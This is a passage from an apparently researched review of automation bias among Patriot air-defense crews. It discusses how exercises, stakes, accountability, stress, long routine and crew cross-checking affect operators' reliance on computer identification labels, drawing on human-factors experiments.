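| Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman | Simulated command task | Yes, as lower accuracy when the aid failed |
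| Adelman and Bresnick | Patriot simulator | No, it measured the effect of information order |
| Hawley | Operational tests of Patriot | No, it reports incidents without rates |
| Henley and the other DASH accounts | Battle-management experiments | No, they report speed, output, quality, trust or workload |

### What an exercise would have to record

Joint combat-identification exercises, in which different services practice telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, could provide better evidence. Real aircraft fly within range of air-defense units, whose crews track them and simulate firing. The organizers know who is flying each aircraft, so they can tell whether a crew "shot down" a friendly one. But a count of these simulated shootdowns would not by itself measure automation bias.

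Suppose the computer labels 50 friendly aircraft hostile, and crews fire simulated shots at six of them. If a second group of equally trained crews sees the same tracks without the labels and fires at five, the aircraft were probably just hard to identify. If the second group fires at none, the labels probably caused most of the errors. Even then, the errors would count as automation bias only if the first group had contrary evidence and time to use it.

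Drzymala and colleagues write that evaluations of Patriot crews frequently score outcomes, such as whether the crew destroyed an incoming missile or avoided friendly fire. On a day when the computer makes no mistakes, a crew that never checks a label can get a perfect score. They recommend adding standard measures of the skills involved in supervising the system, based on behavior that evaluators can observe. For automation bias, the record of each track would need to include:

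- the aircraft's true identity and every label the computer gave it;
- the other evidence available to the crew, and when it arrived;
- what the crew looked at, asked the system and said to other units;
- the time available before the crew had to act, and the rules of engagement in force;
- the crew's decision, including any decision not to intervene in automatic mode.

With this record, evaluators could tell a crew that never saw the contrary evidence from one that saw it and explained it away, and the two would need different remedies. Eye tracking would help, but recordings of console actions and voice circuits would show much of what the crew did to check a label.

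Like the proposed experiment with qualified operators, the exercise should also include correct labels and unreported threats. Without correct labels, a crew could score well by distrusting everything. The War Zone describes such distrust in a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which a fighter pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced that it would be dangerous. Without unreported threats, the exercise would not detect errors of omission.

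A handful of wrong labels would be too few to show that crews rarely accept them. If crews rejected all 20 wrong labels in a test, the true rate at which they accept such labels could still be as high as about 14 percent, using a 95 percent confidence limit. After 60 rejections without an error, the limit would fall to about 5 percent. Both limits are calculated as if each label were an independent test, so repeated decisions by the same few crews would leave more uncertainty.

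Producing that many errors with real aircraft would be difficult and expensive, and crews would start to expect them if they came too close together. A Patriot simulator is a better place to begin, because researchers can present the same wrong label to many crews and remove it for a comparison group. They could then repeat some of these situations in a live exercise to find out whether crews check the computer the same way when the aircraft are real.

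## Lethal stakes, stress and accountability

Even when the aircraft in an exercise are real, the shots are simulated. A Patriot crew that simulates firing on a friendly jet may get a poor evaluation, but the pilot is unharmed. In combat the pilot may die, and if the crew holds its fire on a real missile, the crew may die. Such danger could plausibly make people check the computer more carefully, but it also frightens and hurries them and gives them a reason to want the computer to share the decision.

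### When mistakes cost money

The simplest way to raise the stakes in a laboratory is to pay people for right answers and charge them for wrong ones. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, using questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

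The money reduced the harm from the AI's bad advice a little, but most of the harm remained. In the first of these three experiments, people playing for money asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for those with nothing at stake, and they answered 17 percent of the questions correctly instead of 10 percent. People who played for the same money without any AI answered 33 percent correctly.

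Johnson (2025) got a less encouraging result in *Raising the Stakes*. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of block-shaped creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right about 28 of the 40 pictures. One group read that the disease was mild and stood to lose a £1.50 bonus. The other read that it was life-threatening, stood to lose £4.50 and had to be more accurate to keep it. The high-stakes group took longer over its decisions with the AI, yet made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. People who took longer were more likely to stick to a correct answer against wrong advice in the low-stakes group, but the estimates suggest that taking longer made almost no difference in the high-stakes group.

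This was a small study, and both groups rated the diagnoses as equally important, so the higher stakes may not have felt much higher. Johnson suggests that participants found it hard to confirm their own judgments and deferred to the AI under pressure. If so, extra effort helps only people who have a way to check their judgments. A worried Patriot officer may make a better decision if they can call a controller about a flight plan, but if they can only keep looking at the same ambiguous track, they may take longer and still agree with the computer.

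### Answering for the decision

Soldiers also have to justify their decisions to other people. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of such accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using students and a monitoring task like the one from 1999. They told some students that they would have to justify either their overall performance or one aspect of it. Students made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for the joystick task or response speed.

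This pattern fits the attentional model. A student who expects questions about the joystick task has good reason to watch it and leave the gauges to the aid. People held accountable seem to direct their effort toward whatever they expect to be asked about, so an air-defense unit that judged its crews mainly on speed could not expect them to check more labels.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar experiment with a simulated combat-identification task. The 52 students made more identification errors with an aid that was 60 percent reliable than with one that was 80 percent reliable, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. This is evidence that accountability can prevent the extra errors people make with a less reliable aid, although the students were accountable for much less than an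 officer is.

The evidence from professionals is weaker, since holding pilots accountable made no significant difference in the simulator study by Mosier and colleagues. However, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* that both students and pilots who felt accountable checked more. Perhaps pilots already feel responsible for an aircraft, and an experimenter's questions add little. Soldiers may be the same. In that case, the students' improvement shows what accountability can do for people who start with almost none, and a new reporting requirement would do less for a crew that already expects an inquiry after every mistake. In a thesis reviewing this field, Wilkins found surprisingly little research on accountability in people's work with automation.

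Military officers can also be held accountable both for firing wrongly and for failing to fire. Investigators recommended a reprimand after the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, but an officer who holds fire while a missile hits a ship or base will have to explain that too. The students could satisfy the experimenter by checking more, because the correct answer was always on the screen, whereas an officer can check everything available and still have to risk either shooting down a friendly aircraft or letting a missile through.

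Accountability might even make crews rely more on the computer. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe "moral buffering", in which people protect themselves from guilt by letting a machine share responsibility for a decision. They cite Mary Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) for the idea. In the 1999 experiment, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. The effect of accountability depends largely on which excuses an inquiry will accept. If "the system labeled it hostile" is a good defense and "I doubted the system" is a poor one, an officer who fears punishment has a reason to follow the label.

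### The firing threshold

How sure a crew should be before it fires depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the chance that a track is a hostile missile and not a friendly aircraft. Let *M* be the harm of letting a missile through and *F* the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Holding fire has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and firing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Firing is the better choice when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

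Suppose that commanders judge letting a missile through to be nine times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. The threshold for firing is then a 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent, chance that a track is hostile. A crew facing a track with a 15 percent chance of being hostile should fire, even though the track is probably friendly. Over 100 such tracks, firing every time would destroy 85 friendly aircraft, causing 85 units of harm. Holding fire every time would let 15 missiles through, causing 135 units. Anyone appalled by the 85 aircraft should probably reject the nine-to-one ratio, but given that ratio, the crew has reasoned correctly, and 85 percent of its shots would be wrong even without automation bias.

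The table shows how the threshold changes with the ratio. The third column covers the earlier example of the aircraft in a friendly corridor, which had an 83 percent chance of being hostile. The last column shows how strong the contrary evidence would have to be to justify holding fire when a hostile label is right 95 percent of the time.

| Harm of letting a missile through, relative to shooting down a friendly aircraft | Threshold for firing | Decision at 83 percent | Contrary evidence must be more typical of friendly aircraft by a factor of |
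|---|---|---|---|
| One-ninth as bad | 90% | Hold | About 2 |
| Equally bad | 50% | Fire | 19 |
| Nine times as bad | 10% | Fire | 171 |

Whether danger should make a crew check more therefore depends on the kind of danger. A check is worth making only if it could change the decision. One fairly good clue can change the mind of a crew that mainly fears hitting a friendly aircraft, so it is worth looking for one. But a crew that mainly fears missiles would need extraordinary evidence to hold its fire, so it may have little reason to check. To an observer, it will look as though fear has made this crew trust the computer, when fear has actually lowered its threshold for firing.

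The calculation applies only at the last moment when a shot is still possible. Before that, waiting for more evidence may be better than either firing or deciding to hold. The calculation also assumes that the interceptor is as likely to hit a missile as a friendly aircraft. If it always hit the aircraft but hit the missile only half the time, the threshold would rise from 10 to 18 percent.

Accountability can also change the threshold for firing. An officer who expects the same punishment for shooting down a friendly aircraft as for letting a missile through has a personal threshold of 50 percent, however the commanders weigh the two mistakes. Punishing only friendly fire would raise the threshold, which would presumably save some aircraft but let more missiles through. This differs from the effect in the student experiments, where accountability made people better at finding the right answer.

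A wrong shot is evidence of automation bias only if the information available to the crew put the chance that the track was hostile below the threshold for firing. Under the nine-to-one ratio, that threshold is 10 percent, so a wrong shot would count as evidence of bias if the chance was 5 percent but not if it was 15 percent.

An aid might also change the threshold itself. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how much evidence they require before acting. In a web experiment with 290 people, they compared an aid that gave recommendations with one designed to help people examine hypotheses. People performed equally well with both, but the recommendations lowered the amount of evidence they considered sufficient. If a hostile label had the same effect on a Patriot crew, the crew would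 fire at a lower probability that the target was hostile than its commanders intended. A low threshold is justified only if it comes from the rules or from a deliberate judgment about harm.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving crews an explicit ratio of harms and asking them to estimate the chance that each track is hostile before they decide. If wrong labels made the estimates too high, the labels would have distorted how crews read the evidence. If the estimates stayed accurate but crews with labels fired at lower estimates than crews without them, the labels would have changed the threshold for firing.

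### Imagined danger

Two studies that asked people to imagine danger seem to contradict each other. In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2011) gave 40 people conflicting advice from a human and an automated map, in a convoy experiment that *Leading the Convoy* later adapted. They created three levels of risk by changing how exposed the routes were to attack. At high risk, participants followed the human less. Lyons and Stokes inferred that participants relied more on the automation, although participants reported no difference in which source they intended to rely on.

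Pearson, Welk and colleagues gave 126 students a version of the task in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (2016). They found no significant difference between how often the students followed the human and how often they followed the map. Students who perceived more risk trusted the human more, but perceived risk made no difference to their trust in the automation. Pearson and colleagues also criticized the earlier study because its sample was small and the human's recommendations may have been inconsistent from one trial to the next.

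The studies conflict less than they appear to. Lyons and Stokes varied the risk, whereas Pearson and colleagues asked students afterward how risky the situation had seemed. Students who trusted the human's warnings might have seen more danger as a result, so the link between trust and perceived risk could run in either direction. The participants in the earlier study, who came from an air base, were also much older. Marchand and colleagues suggest that age and professional experience may explain the conflict, and they cite other research in which high risk made people less inclined to choose automation.

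Neither result is much evidence about automation bias. The map showed the locations of past bombs and enemy territory, and it "recommended" a route only in that one route looked safest. Someone who chose that route may have been weighing evidence carefully. Pearson and colleagues concede that the map was not true automation. A Patriot officer faces a similar conflict when battalion disagrees with the screen, but a hostile label is already a conclusion, and the officer has to find the reasons for it.

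### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lethal decision more closely. Participants imagined controlling an armed drone, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images marked with enemy or ally symbols, each for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard whether a robot agreed, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, but its opinions were random.

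When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answers 58 percent of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67 percent of the time in the second (423 participants). In these cases, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. They also reversed about two-thirds of their decisions about whether to kill. Vivid reminders of dead children evidently did not stop people from following the robot's useless advice.

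But the experiments had no low-stakes group, so they cannot show whether the reminders made people rely on the robot more or less. Participants could also check the robot's answer only against a fading memory. Someone who is right 72 percent of the time should switch if they believe the robot is right more often, and participants in the second experiment did rate the robot as more capable than themselves. Their mistake was to believe this without evidence. They were also less willing to change an "ally" to an "enemy" than the reverse, which resembles a firing threshold.

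Dobos and colleagues got a very different result in a study of 81 officer cadets in Australia. The cadets watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and they could shoot by clicking a mouse. The stranger carried a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels resembling the output of AI vision software, and others had none. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the cadets made the right decision.

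The researchers suggest that the cadets relied on their own eyes, perhaps because the instructions had warned them that the labels could be wrong. The warning is probably not the whole explanation, because the students in the 1999 study were warned too. The cadets had no joystick task to distract them, and they could look directly at the object in the stranger's hands. The labels also named objects but did not recommend shooting.

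In the clips with a rifle or a camera, cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger had a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that at the higher video resolution cadets were right about 93 percent of the time with a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time with a camera, so they apparently shot most of the people with cameras. A correct label could have helped here, so ignoring the labels was not a sign of good calibration. The cadets may also have set a low threshold for shooting because they were protecting colleagues. In the clips with a gun or a phone, they were right about 95 percent of the time, which left the labels little room to help.

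Both experiments asked people to imagine killing, but one group followed the machine and the other ignored it. The quality of the evidence probably explains more of this difference than the stakes do. An ambiguous radar track is clearer evidence than a half-remembered symbol but less clear than a rifle in plain view, and a crew's reliance on the computer may likewise vary with the clarity of each track.

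People can also defer to a human adviser. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, asked 62 US military cadets to balance soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. About half changed their answer after advice to minimize total deaths, whether the adviser was a robot (20 of 41) or a human (10 of 21). There was no correct answer, so this was not automation bias. But it suggests that researchers studying lethal decisions need to include a human adviser for comparison before they attribute deference to the computer.

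### What stress and time pressure can tell us

No ethical experiment can make a crew believe that it is about to kill a friendly pilot or be killed by a missile. People who have agreed to take part know that nobody will die, and deceiving them about this could do lasting harm. Johnson misled participants only about a bonus of a few pounds, and still had to explain the deception afterward and ask for their consent again. Researchers can, however, reproduce some of the effects of danger on people.

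McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, tested the effects of stress on 80 people at the Naval Postgraduate School, 75 of them on active duty. Half went through a standard procedure that causes stress through social evaluation and lack of control, and their anxiety scores and levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose. All participants then predicted numbers in a sequence with help from two AI partners. They had heard that both were about 90 percent reliable, but one was right only 60 percent of the time.

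Stress had no significant overall effect on how often people followed either partner. Among the 63 men, stress reduced reliance on the better partner when they did not know they were earning money. Stressed men who did know relied on it most. These results come from dividing a small sample into smaller groups, so they need repeating. Still, they don't support the idea that stress simply makes people obey a computer. If stress instead makes air-defense crews less willing to take good advice, they could let a missile through.

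Time pressure has a clearer effect. McGuire and Bernkopf cite work by Stephen Rice and David Keller in which it increased people's overall reliance on automation. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues studied 28 pathology experts who estimated the proportion of tumor cells in images. Wrong AI advice overturned an initially correct estimate in 7 percent of cases. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. An air-defense crew either fires or doesn't, so how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgment matters more there than the size of the error.

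Of these substitutes, time pressure is the closest to combat, because a simulator can impose the same time limits. Losing a bonus is far less serious than causing a pilot's death, and a stressful interview resembles an inquiry more than an attack. Researchers could combine the three by having the same qualified crews judge the same tracks with more or less time, with and without stress, and with different penalties for each kind of mistake. If every added pressure increased reliance on wrong labels, it would be reasonable to expect combat to increase it further. The existing experiments do not show such a consistent trend, so they cannot be used to predict whether fear will make crews more careful or more obedient to the system.

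## Short sessions, rare failures and months of routine

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commanding general at Fort Bliss, described a Patriot crew's job in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. Hawley reports that this email led to the Army Research Laboratory's study of the 2003 shootdowns. Experiments on automation bias leave out nearly all of this boredom and most of the waiting between failures.

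### How often a crew sees a failure

If a participant completes 100 trials with an aid that is right 80 percent of the time, the participant encounters 20 failures in one session. If a Patriot crew sees 50 tracks in a shift and the computer mislabels one track in 2,000, the crew encounters an error every 40 shifts on average, or about every eight weeks at five shifts a week. Because errors come at irregular intervals, the crew has a 37 percent chance of getting through its first 40 shifts without one.

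The numbers for this crew are invented, and they probably make learning look easier than it is. A crew finds out that a label was wrong only if someone later establishes whose aircraft it was. If that happens for one error in four, the crew learns of an error once every 160 shifts.

Errors concentrated in one kind of track would be even harder to learn about. Suppose that one track in 1,000 is unusual, and that the computer mislabels half of those and nothing else. The overall error rate is still one in 2,000, but the crew sees an unusual track only about once in 20 shifts. It could therefore have excellent evidence that the computer handles ordinary traffic well and almost no evidence about the unusual tracks, where all the errors occur.

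The error rate among tracks that a crew fires on can be higher still. Hawley counts 11 ballistic missile engagements by Patriot in 2003, two of them against friendly aircraft. In peacetime, when no enemy is flying, every hostile label is wrong. Months of quiet service could therefore teach a crew to discount hostile labels, which would be dangerous when a war begins.

### When reliability never changes

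Research on this problem usually starts with Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They gave 40 people four 30-minute sessions with an automated monitor. People caught far more of the monitor's failures when its reliability varied than when it was constant, and those with constant reliability fell behind after about 20 minutes.

So the effect does not take months to appear. The constant conditions also included automation that failed often, which suggests that frequent failures are not enough to keep people alert if the failure rate never changes. On this evidence, a crew whose computer is always slightly unreliable might monitor it no better than a crew whose computer is nearly perfect.

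A real system's reliability changes, for example when new software arrives, but crews may not notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyzes an experiment in which 60 people used an aid whose reliability either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percent without announcement. People were less likely to report a small loss when the aid had started at 90 percent reliability than when it had started at 75 percent. Patriot crews would find a change much harder to notice. If an update doubled the error rate in the example to one in 1,000, a crew would meet an error every 20 shifts instead of every 40, and could not detect the change from its own experience for many months.

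*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them in healthcare. Kahn and colleagues quote the review's finding that people made significantly more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. They infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison does not quite support that inference, because the two kinds of automation differed in average accuracy as well as in how much their accuracy varied. Lyell and Coiera also warn that few of the studies tested whether automation bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

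Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically when they had to make a diagnosis that was hard to verify. Researchers had generally believed that it occurs only when people have several tasks at once. A crew on a quiet shift, with one ambiguous track and nothing else to do, may therefore still be vulnerable.

Accurate aids may make people more likely to miss each failure, but they also fail less often. If a computer mislabels one track in 2,000 and the crew accepts every wrong label, the crew makes one error per 2,000 tracks. If an aid is only 80 percent accurate and the crew catches nine out of ten of its mistakes, the crew makes one error per 50 tracks, or 40 times as many. Reporting only the share of failures each crew missed would make the first crew look far worse.

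A better aid can still worsen overall results. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised some of them. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, who spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. Recruiters can read a résumé themselves, so they lose a lot when they stop trying. Patriot operators who get most of their evidence from the same radar as the computer may have less to add. If so, a more accurate computer would be more likely to improve the overall result.

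### The first failure after a faultless run

A crew may face the computer's first serious error after months in which it seemed always to be right. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) tested a short version of this situation, with one failure in a 30-minute session. More people caught the failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, whether they had a simple monitoring task or a complex one alongside other work. Those who had only the complex task did equally well in both periods. Watching an empty sky resembles the simple task, and handling a raid resembles the complex task with other work, so these results give reason to worry about both.

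*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested whether an automated aid's first failure is more dangerous after a longer run without errors. In the study, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed the system's faults. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis after either five or 20 correct ones. Half the students had already seen it fail once, at the start of the session. The table shows how many of the 22 students in each group followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

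| Experience with the aid | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Had never seen it fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Had seen it fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The attentional model predicts more errors after the longer run. The students who had never seen a failure made fewer errors after it, although the difference could easily be due to chance. This is not strong evidence against the model. In the earlier example, a Patriot crew sees 20 tracks in less than half a shift, so even the longer run was very short by a crew's standards.

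Having seen the aid fail once made a much clearer difference. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Among students who worked through the longer run, those who had seen a failure checked 97 percent of the readings they needed, and the others checked 92 percent. The students who had seen a failure slowly regained trust in the aid as it went on giving correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. If a single failure has such a lasting effect on air defenders, showing them one in training would be an easy safeguard. But the students had to stay careful for only about two hours, whereas the crew in the example would have to do so for eight weeks before it met another error.

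Manzey and colleagues also looked at how the 11 students had gone wrong. Six had not made all the necessary checks. Four had opened all the right readings but could not correctly recall them, and only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid. A crew could likewise go through its checks on every track for months and gradually stop taking in the results.

Professionals can also follow bad advice after a short run of good advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions and then 40 more, 12 of them wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were meant to make the system credible, but every radiologist saw them, so the study cannot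 show how much they contributed to these errors. It shows that an aid can mislead experts even when it is wrong 30 percent of the time.

### How long "long" was

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, provide the most direct evidence that monitoring gets worse with experience. Their participants controlled a simulated flight by hand while watching several displays for failures, with a single automation failure to detect over three sessions. Monitoring was also poorer when the displays were more demanding to check.

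*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation, appears to describe the same research. It also reports that people who said they trusted the automation more monitored it worse. Among the Army aviators described earlier, trust did not predict how much they used automation. The two results are compatible, because two people can use an aid equally often and still differ in how closely they watch it.

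Experiments in this field rarely run longer than a few sessions. The 1993 experiment had four half-hour sessions, or two hours in total. MITRE's *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021), a review by an American research organization, describes a study in which 40 undergraduates completed two 40-minute sessions a day apart. In the dissertation *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, 54 undergraduates completed four 25-minute sessions. Singh, Tiwari and Singh compared short training with automation to long training, which took 60 minutes.

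A decline over a few sessions could continue for months, level off or reverse. In the sampling model that Bagheri and Jamieson applied to existing data, people with reliable automation monitored it more efficiently over time. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that these effects develop "across months and years" in real work, and that it is hard to know how compressing them into a couple of hours changes their strength.

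### How reliance could deepen

Hawley describes trust growing over a much longer period. He writes that after the 1991 Gulf War, the Army's self-congratulation over Patriot led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. The Army also reduced its crews' experience and training.

In this history, trust in the computer grew within an organization, based on one short war, and newer operators inherited it. That mechanism differs from what happens to a participant in an experiment, although the history is often read as a large version of the same thing. An operator who joined in 2002 could trust the computer completely without ever seeing it succeed. The laboratory findings on repeated exposure do not explain that trust, but the opinions of instructors and commanders might.

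Long watches are a separate problem. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly vigilant while nothing happens. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on armored vehicle teams and similar crews, also says that people are poorly suited to watching for infrequent signals, particularly after disrupted sleep. Some people may cope worse than others. In the study MITRE describes, students who scored high on a complacency questionnaire were worse at monitoring, and they also tended to score high on proneness to boredom (a correlation of 0.60).

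Some older evidence points the other way. A 1977 report by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, notes that the usual decline in vigilance has been found almost entirely in simple tasks. It cites a critic, Elliott, who wrote that this kind of decline never appeared in close simulations of sonar or radar search. Performance occasionally fell slowly during two-hour watches, but more often it did not fall at all. The report also notes that signals in modern monitoring work often last a long time. A radar track can stay on the screen for minutes, so an operator who misses it at first may notice it later, whereas the gauges in the 1999 experiment reset after about ten seconds.

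Months of routine can also weaken the skills an operator needs when the computer fails, as Hawley warned in 1994. In an earlier experiment with 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues found a small sign of this within hours. Students who did more of the work themselves got better at stabilizing the system by hand, but those whose aid carried out repairs for them did not. The students did not lose their ability to diagnose faults, and diagnosis is closer to what an air defender does when judging a track.

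Practicing manual control may not make people better at monitoring afterward. In the dissertation with 54 undergraduates, participants detected more malfunctions when they took back manual control, but the improvement disappeared once the automation resumed. An air-defense unit that scheduled occasional manual shifts could preserve its operators' skills and still find them inattentive during automated shifts. Hawley adds that it is difficult to use simulator sessions to train people for the extreme situations in which they would most need to intervene.

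### How crews could learn the computer's quirks

Experience can also teach people which checks are worth making. In the experiment with 56 students, participants gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but they still checked more than 90 percent of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. They checked less without giving up much protection, as Moray and Inagaki would recommend.

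Students with the most automated aid, however, often skipped the most laborious check, which was to intervene in the system and watch how it responded when a fault was complicated. If Patriot crews save effort in the same way, they will keep glancing at a track's speed and height but stop calling a controller about its flight plan. The call is more valuable because it brings in evidence that the computer may not have used.

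Schuler and Yang also found that people depended more on an aid as they gained experience. The 41 participants did a tracking task while looking for threats with an imperfect aid, and their scores rose along with their dependence on it. However, many of them settled on either always following the aid or never following it. Either strategy may be a reasonable response to the aid's average accuracy, but adopting one is different from learning when the aid fails.

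Hawley argues that crews should build trust in the system step by step and adjust it to the situation, so that they know when the system needs more scrutiny. But he reports that routine Army personnel practices move Patriot operators out of hands-on roles before they become truly proficient. As of 2017, the Army had also not substantially lengthened their training.

Rotation may help by limiting how long any operator's checking can decline. In the example, though, more than a third of operators who left after 40 shifts would never have encountered an error, and the rest would take what they had learned with them unless they had recorded it. Crews can also encounter equipment failures before an accident. On the cruiser USS Gettysburg, IFF equipment was failing before the crew shot down a US Navy jet in 2024.

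Crews could learn faster by sharing the errors they find. If 20 crews with the same error rate found and reported every wrong label, each crew would hear of a new one every two shifts on average. Sharing errors would fit what Hawley calls "intelligent wariness", which he attributes to aircraft carrier deck crews, nuclear submarines and air traffic control facilities. These groups perform reliably in unpredictable conditions, so long periods of routine need not lead to complacency. In Hawley's judgment, Patriot units had not reached that standard.

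### Which errors short experiments understate

Short experiments probably understate the chance that a crew will miss any one event the computer fails to report (an error of omission). In experiments, people were worse at catching a single failure late in a session, and their monitoring declined over several sessions. Crews face longer watches and rarer failures. The main reason to doubt this is that a slow aircraft stays on the screen long enough for a crew to find it on a second look. A ballistic missile allows much less time, so experiments are likely to understate the chance of a miss most for ballistic missiles.

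It is less clear whether short experiments understate or overstate the risk of errors of commission. Participants who see an aid fail every few minutes have more reason to be suspicious than a crew that has never seen a wrong label, and in the life-support experiment even one earlier failure reduced these errors from 20 to 5 percent. This suggests that short experiments understate the risk for newer crews, though they could overstate it for veterans who know which tracks the computer mislabels. Understatement seems more likely because Patriot operators tend to leave early, but the experiment that varied how long the aid ran without a fault found no sign that longer runs make these errors more common.

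Both judgments concern the chance of an error when the aid fails. But the experiments greatly overstate the number of errors per shift, because their aids fail so often.

### What logs from a deployment would show

Logs from long deployments could settle much of this, but no published study appears to have used them to follow air-defense crews. Errors would accumulate slowly, because twenty crews working one shift a day would together see about 1,000 tracks daily and only one wrong label every two days. But those crews would also make about 1,000 decisions a day on whether to check a label, which is enough to detect quite small changes in how often they check.

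For each track, analysts would need the label, the kind of track, every query the operator made, and the aircraft's identity if anyone later established it. They would also need to know how long the operator had been on watch, how long they had been in the job, and when they last learned that a label was wrong. Following the same operators over time would be better than comparing new operators with veterans, because those who stay may differ from those who leave.

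If crews come to rely on the computer more, their queries should keep falling as long as it makes no errors, even for tracks they may fire on. If crews learn which kinds of track it mislabels, a growing share of their queries should go to those tracks. If boredom is the main problem, checking should decline within each watch and recover at the start of the next.

Counting queries would miss operators who look at the evidence without taking it in. In the experiment with 56 students, 18 followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, even though 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the mistake spent noticeably longer on each reading when it contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. The logs should record how long operators spend on each piece of evidence. If they spend the same few seconds whether or not the evidence agrees with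 the label, they have probably stopped reading it.

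## Individuals and crews

When an operator stops reading the evidence, an assistant at the next console may still be reading it. Airlines count on this backup. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002), in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*, write that monitoring and cross-checking by the crew can be "the last line of defense". A Patriot battery seems to have several such lines, because a battalion oversees both the officer and the assistant. They give less protection if the second person tends to miss the same errors as the first.

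### What a second person could add

Suppose that two operators each miss 40 percent of an aid's errors, about the rate at which the aided students missed unannounced events in 1999. If their misses are independent, the share of errors that both miss is 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4). If they always miss the same errors, that share is 40 percent, and the second operator adds nothing. In principle, they could bring it below 16 percent by dividing the work so that each watches what the other neglects.

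Two people can miss the same errors without influencing each other, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose that half the errors are easy and each operator misses 10 percent of them, while the other half are hard and each operator misses 70 percent. Each operator then misses 40 percent overall. Both miss the same 1 percent of the easy errors and 49 percent of the hard ones, or 25 percent of the total.

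| How the two operators work | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| Their misses are independent | 16% |
| As above, but half the errors are easy and half are hard | 25% |
| Independent, but the second speaks up about only half of the errors they notice | 28% |
| Independent, but each relies on the other and misses 60 percent | 36% |
| They always miss the same errors | 40% |

If relying on each other raised two operators' individual miss rates to 63 percent, the pair would do no better than one operator who misses 40 percent when working alone.

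A second person can also raise false doubts. If each operator wrongly doubts 5 percent of correct hostile labels, and either can stop a shot, the crew will hold its fire on nearly 10 percent of the targets it should engage.

### Students in pairs

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared 48 students who worked alone with 96 who worked in pairs. They all did the monitoring task from the 1999 experiment, cut from eight trials to four, with an aid that again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. In each pair, a "pilot" worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch for events while solving as many of 75 two-digit multiplication problems as possible. These problems stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

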